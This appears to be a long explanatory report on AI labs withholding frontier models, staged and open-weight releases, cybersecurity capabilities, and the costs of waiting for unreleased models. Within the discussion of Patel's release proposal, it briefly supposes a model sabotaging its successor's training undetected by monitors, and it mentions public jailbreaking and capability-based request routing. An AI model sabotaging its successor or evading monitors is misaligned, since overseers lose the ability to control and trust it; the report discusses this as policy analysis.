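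The first option would produce the outcome the AI Futures post warns about. Anthropic seems to accept part of the warning. Its spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for a recent model to allow for more security.

### Making labs release a model before it builds the next

In late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a legal waiting period during which a lab could not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. The period might last 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed amending this so that the model would have to be available to the public for at least 90 days before the lab could use it to build a successor.

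Patel would still let labs take the time to build safeguards and have the public version refuse to help with frontier AI research. Patel argues that using a model to build the next one is far more dangerous than anything the public does with it. A lab that doesn't trust its monitors to catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon should not trust them to catch the model sabotaging its successor's training.

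Patel also claims, too broadly, that the problems a lab must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. The public includes people who will spend weeks trying to jailbreak a model, while a lab's researchers are relatively few and known to the lab. A model that is easy to jailbreak could therefore be unsafe to release to the public but fairly safe for those researchers to use. Patel's claim is more plausible for the model's own misbehavior, which can happen without a malicious user.

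The rule could slow research a great deal. If it had applied to Mythos from the start, with the June release of Fable 5 counting as the public version, Anthropic could not have used the model for AI research until 7 September, more than six months after staff got it. Anthropic would also have had a strong reason to rush, since releasing Fable 5 a month earlier, with weaker safeguards, would have let the research begin a month earlier. Mowshowitz feared in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the incentives under Patel's proposal "would be too perverse".

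AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found Patel's case very convincing overall, but doubted that a trouble-free period of public use would show much about whether a model could safely be used to build its successor. There is good reason to doubt this, because if the public version refuses to do frontier research, three months without trouble reveal little about how the model behaves when it does that research.

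### Who is left off the access list?

Restricted access helps the organisations on the list first. Project Glasswing reached only about 200, and GPT-5.6 Sol's preview began with around 20.

Organisations without access to Mythos still benefit when those with access fix shared software. A small clinic is safer if Mozilla repairs Firefox or volunteers repair Linux. But nobody in the program will scan the clinic's own booking system, or the software a foreign tax office wrote for itself. Those organisations would have to wait for a public model or find a partner willing to scan their code.

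The US government can also cut off other countries' access overnight, as it did with Fable 5 in June. A hospital network in Brazil or Poland that relied on a restricted American model would have to plan for another cutoff.

Researchers lose the ability to check claims. Even METR, which had unusually deep access to Anthropic, could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, but other researchers cannot test its conclusions against the missing evidence.

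Labs can reduce these drawbacks without giving everyone full access. Anthropic has done this since June through Fable 5, wider vetting, and code scans that share only the results. The people who lose most now are those who need the blocked functions but can't pass the checks. They are far fewer than those who had no access in April.

### Does delay give labs too much power?

A lab that keeps its best model to itself can use it to write code, run experiments and plan strategy while competitors and regulators use weaker ones. Patel cites a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational Awareness estimated that Anthropic's own use made up roughly a third of all Claude usage, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. The fund also estimated that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power went to training, experiments or the company's own use of Claude. These are an investor's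 estimates, but they are consistent with METR's finding that AI does a substantial part of Anthropic's research.

Patel expects the gap to widen because releasing a model takes a lot of extra work. The lab has to build classifiers, prepare secure systems with its cloud partners, deal with lawyers, and train the model for tasks its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. Each release may also anger the public if it eliminates jobs. If a lab believes that reaching superintelligence first would earn far more than selling today's models, it might decide that releasing them isn't worth the trouble.

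So far, the labs have not behaved that way. Anthropic and OpenAI both released Mythos-class models within a few months in 2026, at least partly because they need customers to pay for their research. Withholding a model means giving up sales, so it is an expensive way to seek power while a lab depends on that income. Patel worries about what happens when labs no longer need the income.

Chosen partners can benefit too. Project Glasswing's launch partners had a nine-week lead over many competitors that had nothing comparable. A company that fixes its products first can advertise them as safer. Nine weeks is probably too short to change a market, especially if partners spend it patching their own code. If the lead were a year, the lab that picked the partners would have considerable influence over which companies won.

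However, releasing models faster would not necessarily spread power. The AI Futures post concedes that rivals can use a public model to speed up their own research. Some of those rivals might be less careful than the lab that built the model, or might answer to an authoritarian government.

### Is "too dangerous to release" a sales pitch?

Customers who hear that a model is dangerous also learn that it is powerful. A bank has an obvious reason to want a model that has found thousands of serious flaws. Sceptics can also point to OpenAI's early warnings about GPT-2.

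AISI and Epoch AI provided independent evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually capable, so pure marketing is an unlikely explanation. Axios, citing The Information, reported that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI. Those investors presumably didn't think the warnings were helping sales. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible, though investors aren't neutral judges.

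A shortage of computing power is a more plausible partial explanation for the April restriction. Mythos Preview's price was much higher than Fable 5's, which suggests it was expensive to run. Anthropic might have struggled to offer it to everyone even without security concerns.

But a shortage of computing power can't explain the restrictions since June. Anthropic now offers the public the same underlying model for most requests, and the weaker model that answers the rest also uses computing power. A lab trying to save capacity would do better to limit each customer's usage.

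A lab may also hold back a model for good reasons and still enjoy the publicity. The more serious problem is that a lab can make impressive claims about a model that almost nobody else can examine. Outsiders should give such claims more weight when an independent body has tested the model, as AISI did with Mythos Preview.

### What happens when open weights follow?

In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. It made the model available on its own servers and promised to release the weights by 4 November (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot first removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models could do. To measure the effect,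 Moonshot compared the model with a version trained on the full data, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts to its training data | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also kept its score below that of DeepSeek's model, so by this measure Moonshot achieved its stated aim. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, probably because a model that writes and understands code well can work out much of what it needs for an attack, even if it was trained on less text about hacking.

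In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI independently tested both models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones, and they performed about equally well. Neither completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in early November, so anyone with the right hardware could then run a model with roughly the attacking ability that Anthropic had limited to vetted defenders in June.

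That hardware is expensive. Even at half a byte per parameter, 3 trillion parameters take about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But a criminal group could rent suitable machines, and a government could easily afford them.

Moonshot could not have staged this release the way Anthropic staged Fable 5, because it lost control of every copy once it published the weights. It can't send risky requests to a weaker model, reserve some functions for vetted users or withdraw the model if someone finds a jailbreak.

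A developer therefore has to do almost all the staging of an open-weight model before publishing the weights. It can first run the model on its own servers, let outside testers examine it, or give the weights to a few trusted partners. It can publish a smaller version before the full one, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It can also leave dangerous material out of training, which should be harder to undo than trained refusals because users would have to teach the model the missing material. Moonshot allowed only 12 days between opening its hosted service and its deadline for publishing the weights, which left little time to learn from customers.

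Other labs can still gain a limited amount of time by withholding a model. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyberattack skills, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. K3.1 Pro fits that estimate, since its weights came out almost five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and almost seven after it announced Mythos Preview. Withholding a model may also lengthen the lag somewhat, because developers of open-weight models can't train on the answers of a model they can't use.

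Defenders with access to newer closed models stay ahead of attackers using open ones only if they have fixed the flaws that the open models can find. On 2 November, two days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, maintainers still had not patched most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software.

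## Does speculation about unreleased models distract people from the tools they have?

People who put off using AI because a better model may be coming lose the benefit of the current one while they wait. For most users, that loss is larger than the trouble of switching models later. No study seems to have directly measured how often rumours cause such delays, so the argument relies on arithmetic, research on older technologies and a few cases. Some people, including security teams, regulators and companies signing long contracts, do need to think about models they can't use yet.

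### How outsiders hear about unreleased models

Labs sometimes tell the public about unreleased models themselves, as OpenAI did when it warned about GPT-6 Astra four weeks before the launch. Executives also hint at them. In autumn 2024, Sam Altman posted that he was excited for "the winter constellations to rise soon", apparently a reference to Orion, the code name of an unreleased OpenAI model.

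Some models appear in public without a developer's name. On 11 March 2026, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to dozens of models. Many people suspected that it was DeepSeek's long-awaited V4. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reports that Hunter Alpha's profile listed a trillion parameters and a context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) of up to a million tokens, which resembled what Chinese media expected of V4. Its training data also ended in May 2025, the same cutoff that DeepSeek's own chatbot gave.

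A week later, the phone and car maker Xiaomi revealed that Hunter Alpha was an early build of its own MiMo-V2-Pro. The head of Xiaomi's model team had worked at DeepSeek. A similar mystery in February had lasted five days before the Chinese company Zhipu AI confirmed that a model called Pony Alpha belonged to its GLM-5 system.

Anonymous tests are the least distracting source of speculation, because people can use the model while they argue about who made it. Users ran more than a trillion tokens through Hunter Alpha, which Xiaomi had released anonymously. Xiaomi got feedback that wasn't influenced by its name, but users gave up some privacy because the provider logged everything they typed.

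Leaks reveal more about a lab's plans. In late March 2026, Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*. The system behind Anthropic's blog made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. The files included a draft post announcing a model called Claude Mythos. Anthropic closed the store after Fortune contacted it, blamed human error, and confirmed that a few customers were testing a new model. Five days later, Nolan reported a separate accident involving Claude Code in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026).

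### What the Mythos leak got right

What Anthropic did next largely matched the draft. The table compares the draft with the 7 April announcement and the months after. Some details of the draft come from The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

| Subject | Leaked draft | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Mythos" in one version, "Capybara" in another | Called the model Claude Mythos Preview |
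| Cyber ability | "Far ahead" of any other model | Reported thousands of zero-days |
| First users | A small early-access group, to give defenders a head start | Gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing |
| Cost | Very expensive to run and to use | Charged partners two and a half times what Fable 5 later cost |
| Wider access | Gradual expansion through the API, with a more efficient model before any general release | Said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, then released Fable 5 in June |

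Anthropic had also told Fortune that early-access customers were already trying the model. The April announcement supported this, since Anthropic said many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks.

The draft was least reliable about what ordinary customers would get. Those waiting to buy Mythos or Capybara never could, and instead got Fable 5, a newer and cheaper model of the same class with restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. The leak could not have revealed this, because Anthropic had apparently not yet worked out how to release such a model safely.

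Within days, social media users were mixing the leaked facts with inventions, such as the claim that Mythos had 10 trillion parameters. In *Claude Mythos*, the security blogger Neas traced what was known and found the number in neither Fortune's reporting nor Anthropic's statements. The leaked draft was a blog post, with headings and a publication date, that Anthropic had written to announce a product, so Neas was too generous in considering it more candid than launch-day marketing. Its claims deserved the same caution as those in any other launch post until outsiders had tested the model.

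Investors sold cybersecurity shares without waiting for tests of the unreleased model. On 27 March, the day after Fortune's story, an exchange-traded fund of cybersecurity companies fell 4.5%. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks each lost about 6%, and Tenable lost 9%. Higgins (2026) reported that Zscaler also fell sharply the following Monday. Eleven days after the first falls, Anthropic named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as launch partners with early access to the model.

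The falls in share prices show that people will act on news of a model they can't use, but they don't show that anyone was distracted from existing tools. Security shares had also dipped in February, when Anthropic launched an actual product, Claude Code Security. Investors may have been worried about the general direction of AI and reminded of it by each piece of news.

### Orion and GPT-5

Rumours about Orion were less reliable. In October 2024, The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to release it in December and that Microsoft engineers were preparing to host it. Altman called the story "random fantasy". A day later, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that a model code-named Orion would not come out that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI confirms its potential GPT-4 successor won't launch this year* (2024).

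The Verge was right that Orion existed, but the date it reported turned out to be wrong. Altman's denial was unreliable too, since it could easily have led readers to think the model didn't exist.

OpenAI released Orion on 27 February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. Earlier reports had suggested it would be far better than GPT-4, but by the time of its release Altman was warning that it "won't crush benchmarks". *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees who said that OpenAI had originally meant the model to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the across-the-board jump in ability the company wanted. GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, OpenAI's existing model, and at first only people paying $200 a month could use it in ChatGPT.

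GPT-4.5 clearly beat GPT-4o on some tests, especially of general knowledge. But many early users found it worse at mathematics, coding and logic than o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI had already released. A programmer who ignored those models while waiting for Orion would have spent months without a good tool, then received one less suited to programming.

Speculation can also spoil people's judgement of a model once it arrives. Altman promoted GPT-5 in August 2025 with a picture of the Death Star, the giant weapon from *Star Wars*. According to The Week's *GPT-5*, users disliked the launch so much that OpenAI restored access to an older model. Marcus reported in *GPT 5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* that bettors on Polymarket cut the odds of OpenAI having the best model at the end of the month from 75% to 14% within an hour.

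People can be disappointed by a new model within an hour, but finding out what it can do at work takes longer. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5* argued that people had underestimated the model for reasons unrelated to its quality. OpenAI had set tight usage limits, and the feature that chose a version of the model for each request was broken. Many people also judged the basic GPT-5 when they should have been testing GPT-5-Thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering. GPT-5 may have fallen short of Altman's promises and still have been more useful than its first reviewers believed.

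Franzen (2026) opened *'Welcome to the AGI era'* by declaring that the rumours about GPT-6 Astra had all been true "and then some", but did not list them.

These cases are famous, so they can't give a success rate for rumours in general. They suggest that outsiders learn fairly reliably that a model exists, but much less reliably when it will arrive, what they will be able to do with it and whether it will suit their work. A user deciding whether to wait mostly needs the less reliable information. In March 2026, for example, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model code-named Spud and that Altman had told staff it could "really accelerate the economy", but neither detail would help an accountant choose software.

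### When is it worth waiting?

Imagine two people who could both use AI at work. One starts with the present model and switches when the next one arrives. The other waits for the next one. Let *b* be the monthly benefit of the present tool, *W* the number of months until the next one, and *m* the cost of switching later. The person who starts now gains *bW* before the new model comes out and then pays *m*. Starting now is therefore better whenever

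*bW* > *m*.

Suppose the present tool saves 40 hours a month, switching to it takes 30 hours, and the next tool is four months away. Starting now saves a net 40 × 4 − 30 = 130 hours over those four months. If switching takes 200 hours, starting now loses 40 hours, so waiting is better. The table shows how the result changes with the length of the wait.

| Months until the next model | Gain from starting now if switching takes 30 hours | Gain from starting now if switching takes 200 hours |
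|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | −160 hours |
| 2 | 50 hours | −120 hours |
| 4 | 130 hours | −40 hours |
| 6 | 210 hours | 40 hours |

Both people have the next model from month *W* onwards, so its benefits cancel out and its quality does not appear in the formula. A rumour that the next model will be astonishing is therefore no reason to wait, unless using the present one makes it harder to switch.

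People can easily overestimate *m*, which should include only effort that the person who waits avoids. Setting up the first tool and moving work out of it both count. Learning the new model does not, because both people have to do that. Someone who has spent four months learning to give clear instructions and check a model's answers may learn the next one faster, which would make *m* smaller.

For someone who only types questions into a chat page, *m* is close to zero, since changing models may take one click. It is much larger for a hospital that has to test a new system, get legal approval and retrain its staff. The hospital can still start now and decide later whether to switch. Suppose switching takes 200 hours, the current model saves 40 hours a month and the next one will save 60. A hospital that starts now and keeps the old model will have saved 160 hours by the time the new one comes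 out. A hospital that waits for the new model then gains 20 hours a month on the first, so it needs eight months to catch up.

Uncertain release dates make waiting riskier. Suppose someone in late October 2024 believed the report that Orion would be released in December, and had a monthly benefit *b* of 40 hours and a switching time *m* of 100 hours. A two-month wait looked sensible because it would give up 80 hours of benefit to avoid 100 hours of switching. Orion took four months, so the wait gave up 160 hours, 60 more than it saved.

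Someone who started waiting when Mythos leaked on 26 March would have waited about two and a half months, until Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. At 40 hours a month, they would have lost about 100 hours. Anyone who missed the three days before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 had to wait until July. Biologists gained even less by waiting, because the classifiers sent nearly all of their requests to a model that was already public.

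A person who waits for the next model is also likely to face the same choice again, and someone who always waits will never start using one. Anthropic, for example, followed Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 and then, in November, Fable 5.2.

The formula assumes that the present tool is useful, which may not be true. If correcting a model's mistakes takes more time than its answers save, *b* is negative and waiting for a better model makes sense. But a user can find that out only by trying the present model on real work, and a week's trial gives a far better estimate of *b* than rumours about its successor.

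### Do announcements make people delay?

Economists have studied this question for other technologies. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in a 1976 paper, reprinted in 1983 as a chapter called *On technological expectations*, that what businesses expect from future technology strongly affects when they adopt the technology already on sale, an effect he thought other economists had neglected. A company's seemingly irrational refusal to buy an obviously better machine may make sense if its managers expect an even better one soon.

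Faster progress can slow adoption. A factory that buys a machine just before a better one comes out is left with equipment that has lost much of its value. The faster machines improve, the more often this happens, and the more reason factories have to delay buying.

Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, modeled how companies decide whether to adopt the best current technology when they expect it to improve, then tested the model's predictions against data. The results supported Rosenberg's argument. This makes it plausible that expectations about AI also delay its use, though a study from 1994 can't show by how much.

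The best-known example is the Osborne 1, a portable computer. In early 1983, Adam Osborne, whose company sold it, began publicising its successor, the Executive, before it was on sale. Dealers cancelled their orders for the Osborne 1, sales almost stopped for several months, and the company went bankrupt that September. People now use the term "Osborne effect" for a fall in sales that a company causes by announcing its next product too early.

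The early announcement may have hurt Osborne badly, but it was probably not the only reason the company failed and may not have been the main one. Kaypro, a rival, was already taking Osborne's customers with a computer that cost less than the Osborne 1 and had a 9-inch screen instead of a 5-inch one. According to later accounts, Osborne also spent about $2 million turning $150,000 worth of leftover circuit boards into complete computers of the older model.

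The effect should be weaker for AI than it was for computers. An Osborne 1 cost $1,995, and the buyer was stuck with it. Someone who pays for a model by the month can stop at the end of the month, and a developer who pays by the token can stop at any time, so *m* in the formula is small. Rosenberg's argument applies better to a company that is about to buy servers to run open-weight models, or to spend a year building software around one lab's product.

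Hinting at its next model might reduce a lab's sales of the current one, but it can also keep customers from moving to a rival. Software companies have long faced accusations of announcing products years early for that purpose. A lab preparing to go public has another reason to tell investors that something impressive is coming. The Decoder expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to time their strongest releases with their planned stock market listings in mind.

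Labs could measure the effect on their own customers. If the Mythos leak made people put off buying, Anthropic's records should show fewer new subscriptions or smaller contracts in the following days than in similar weeks. This comparison would still be hard to interpret, because the leak was also free publicity and may have attracted customers who had never considered Claude.

### What defenders could do without Mythos

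On the day Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, it advised defenders without access to start using public models at once instead of waiting. *Claude Mythos preview* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had found high- and critical-severity flaws "almost everywhere we looked", including in web applications, encryption libraries and the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview found more flaws, and worse ones, but Anthropic thought that a company that had never used a language model to look for bugs could probably find hundreds with the models already available.

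By then, Opus 4.6 had a record of finding security flaws. According to Neas, Anthropic's researchers reported in February that it had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software, some of them decades old. In GhostScript, a program that processes documents, the model read the record of past changes and found one that fixed a security flaw. It then found the same kind of mistake, still unfixed, in another part of the code.

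Public models could also help with sorting bug reports, removing duplicates, drafting patches and checking cloud systems for bad settings, according to a list from Anthropic that Old Dominion University (2026) reproduced. Anthropic recommended trying language models on every security task that people still did by hand.

Anthropic sells these models, so it had a commercial reason to recommend them. But its critics' arguments strengthened the case for using them. Bruce Schneier doubted that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and if he was right, defenders had less to gain from waiting for it.

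The release of Fable 5 settled the question for most of them. A security engineer who had waited nine weeks for it still got answers about software flaws from an Opus model, and could have used an Opus model during those weeks to find and fix flaws.

Waiting was also dangerous because the changed code in a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only a flaw's public catalogue number and a reference to the code change that fixed it, and the model wrote a working exploit by itself. Skilled researchers had typically needed days or weeks to write such an exploit. Anyone who has not installed the patch by the time an attacker has a working exploit is exposed, so Anthropic urged organisations to install updates faster.

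Anthropic gave more detailed instructions three days later in *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026). It advised organisations to patch internet-facing systems within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. It also advised them to scan their own code with the kind of model an attacker would use, starting with a single internet-facing service, and to set aside engineers' time to fix what the scan finds. Anthropic also suggested rehearsing for five security incidents in the same week, because the usual exercise covers only one.

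Anthropic's first recommendation for small organisations without security staff was automatic updates, which require no AI. It called them the most effective step available. It also recommended passkeys, which replace passwords and are much harder to steal, and paying a provider to run databases and email.

After testing Mythos Preview, the UK AI Security Institute similarly recommended regular security updates, strict access controls, careful system configuration, and logs of system activity. It also pointed organisations to Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme that covers common online threats, whether or not attackers use AI. Its tests had mainly shown that the model could break into poorly protected networks, and basic precautions leave a system better protected.

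Using present tools better can help only to a limited extent. Open-source maintainers already had a large backlog of reports, and another scan would only have added to it. Anthropic asked people to send only reports that a person had checked and was willing to sign. A public model can probably help an overworked maintainer most by sorting old reports or drafting patches rather than finding more flaws.

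### How much do people leave unused?

The evidence that current models can do more than people often get from them is better than the evidence on how many people underuse them. Anthropic wrote in April that humans had reviewed most long-running commercial code many times but that no frontier model had ever examined it. Anthropic gave no figures, and it would profit if companies acted on the claim. Still, companies using Claude Security with a public model quickly found previously unnoticed flaws, which fits the claim.

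A model's results also depend on how much computing a user lets it use. In the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, models kept making progress as the institute raised their token limits without changing their weights, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the highest limit. Someone who gives up on a model after one short answer may therefore be reacting to how little computing they let it use as much as to the model's ability.

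The software around a model also affects how well it performs. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. Franzen reported that OpenAI's Astra scored 98.6%, far above the ordinary runs of other models on the public leaderboard, but that OpenAI had used its own software to run the test. The month before, the chip company NVIDIA had scored 100% on the test's 25 public environments with AVO, a system that manages a model's work over long tasks. Developers can study public environments in advance, so part of that score may reflect preparation for those games. Even so, the result suggests that a company disappointed by a model might gain more from improving its tools and instructions than from waiting for the next release.

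Newer models do bring real gains. On a set of computer-use tasks, Astra succeeded 72.6% of the time and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 65.7% of the time and took about 75 minutes. For a company running thousands of such tasks, nearly halving the time is worth a switch. But Sol could already complete about two-thirds of the tasks, and a company that had not yet used it for such work had more to gain from starting than from Astra's improvement over Sol.

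None of this shows that rumours are why people leave a model's abilities unused. Employers may forbid AI tools, staff may lack training, or the work may involve confidential records. Some people distrust AI for good reasons, including its mistakes. Speculation about future models probably explains only part, and perhaps a small part, of the delay in using current ones.

Reading about future models also takes time, but rarely much. An hour a week spent on rumours is about four hours a month, a tenth of the benefit in the example above. People lose more when they put off a decision because of the rumours.

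### Who should plan for models they can't use?

Replacing old equipment or dividing a network into isolated parts can take years, so a security team at a hospital, for example, can't wait until a dangerous model is public to start preparing. In April, Anthropic expected AI to find vast numbers of old bugs and combine them into working exploits within 24 months. By June, it expected many rivals to have Mythos-class models within a year.

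Such planning concerns a type of capability rather than a particular product. The hospital needs to assume that attackers will soon be able to turn a published patch into an exploit within hours. It can plan for this without knowing whether the first model to do it is called Mythos or Capybara, how many parameters it has, or which company makes it. According to a paper quoted on longform.social, being "Mythos-ready" is "not about reacting to one model or announcement" but about closing the gap between how fast people find vulnerabilities and how fast an organisation can respond.

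*Claude Mythos is redefining the cyberthreat landscape*, from ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security professionals, likewise advises operators of power plants and other critical systems to segment their networks and make sure they can rebuild systems quickly. Those measures would be worthwhile even if every rumour about the next model were false.

Twelve days before the official announcement, the Mythos leak revealed Anthropic's warning of a coming "wave" of models that could outpace defenders. Security teams could use that warning to decide what to prepare for, but the debate over 10 trillion parameters gave them no useful information.

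Regulators have to ask about specific unreleased models, because a lab may use one internally for months. An official who looked only at public products would have missed Mythos Preview in February, when Anthropic's staff were already using it. A credible leak can give a regulator reason to question the lab, but guessing is a poor substitute for the right to see test results. A rule that covers any model above a capability threshold will also last longer than one written for a single model in the news.

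Companies signing long contracts also need to think ahead, but they don't need to predict a release date. Suppose a company signs a three-year contract for a tool that saves 40 hours a month, and four months later a competitor offers one that saves 60. If the contract ties the company to the old tool, it loses 20 hours a month for 32 months, or 640 hours. If it can change tools and switching takes 30 hours, it comes out 610 hours ahead. It is therefore worth paying something for a shorter contract, or for one that lets the company choose among several models. The company can then start using AI immediately, switch when something better comes out, and keep what it has if the new model is a disappointment like GPT-4.5.
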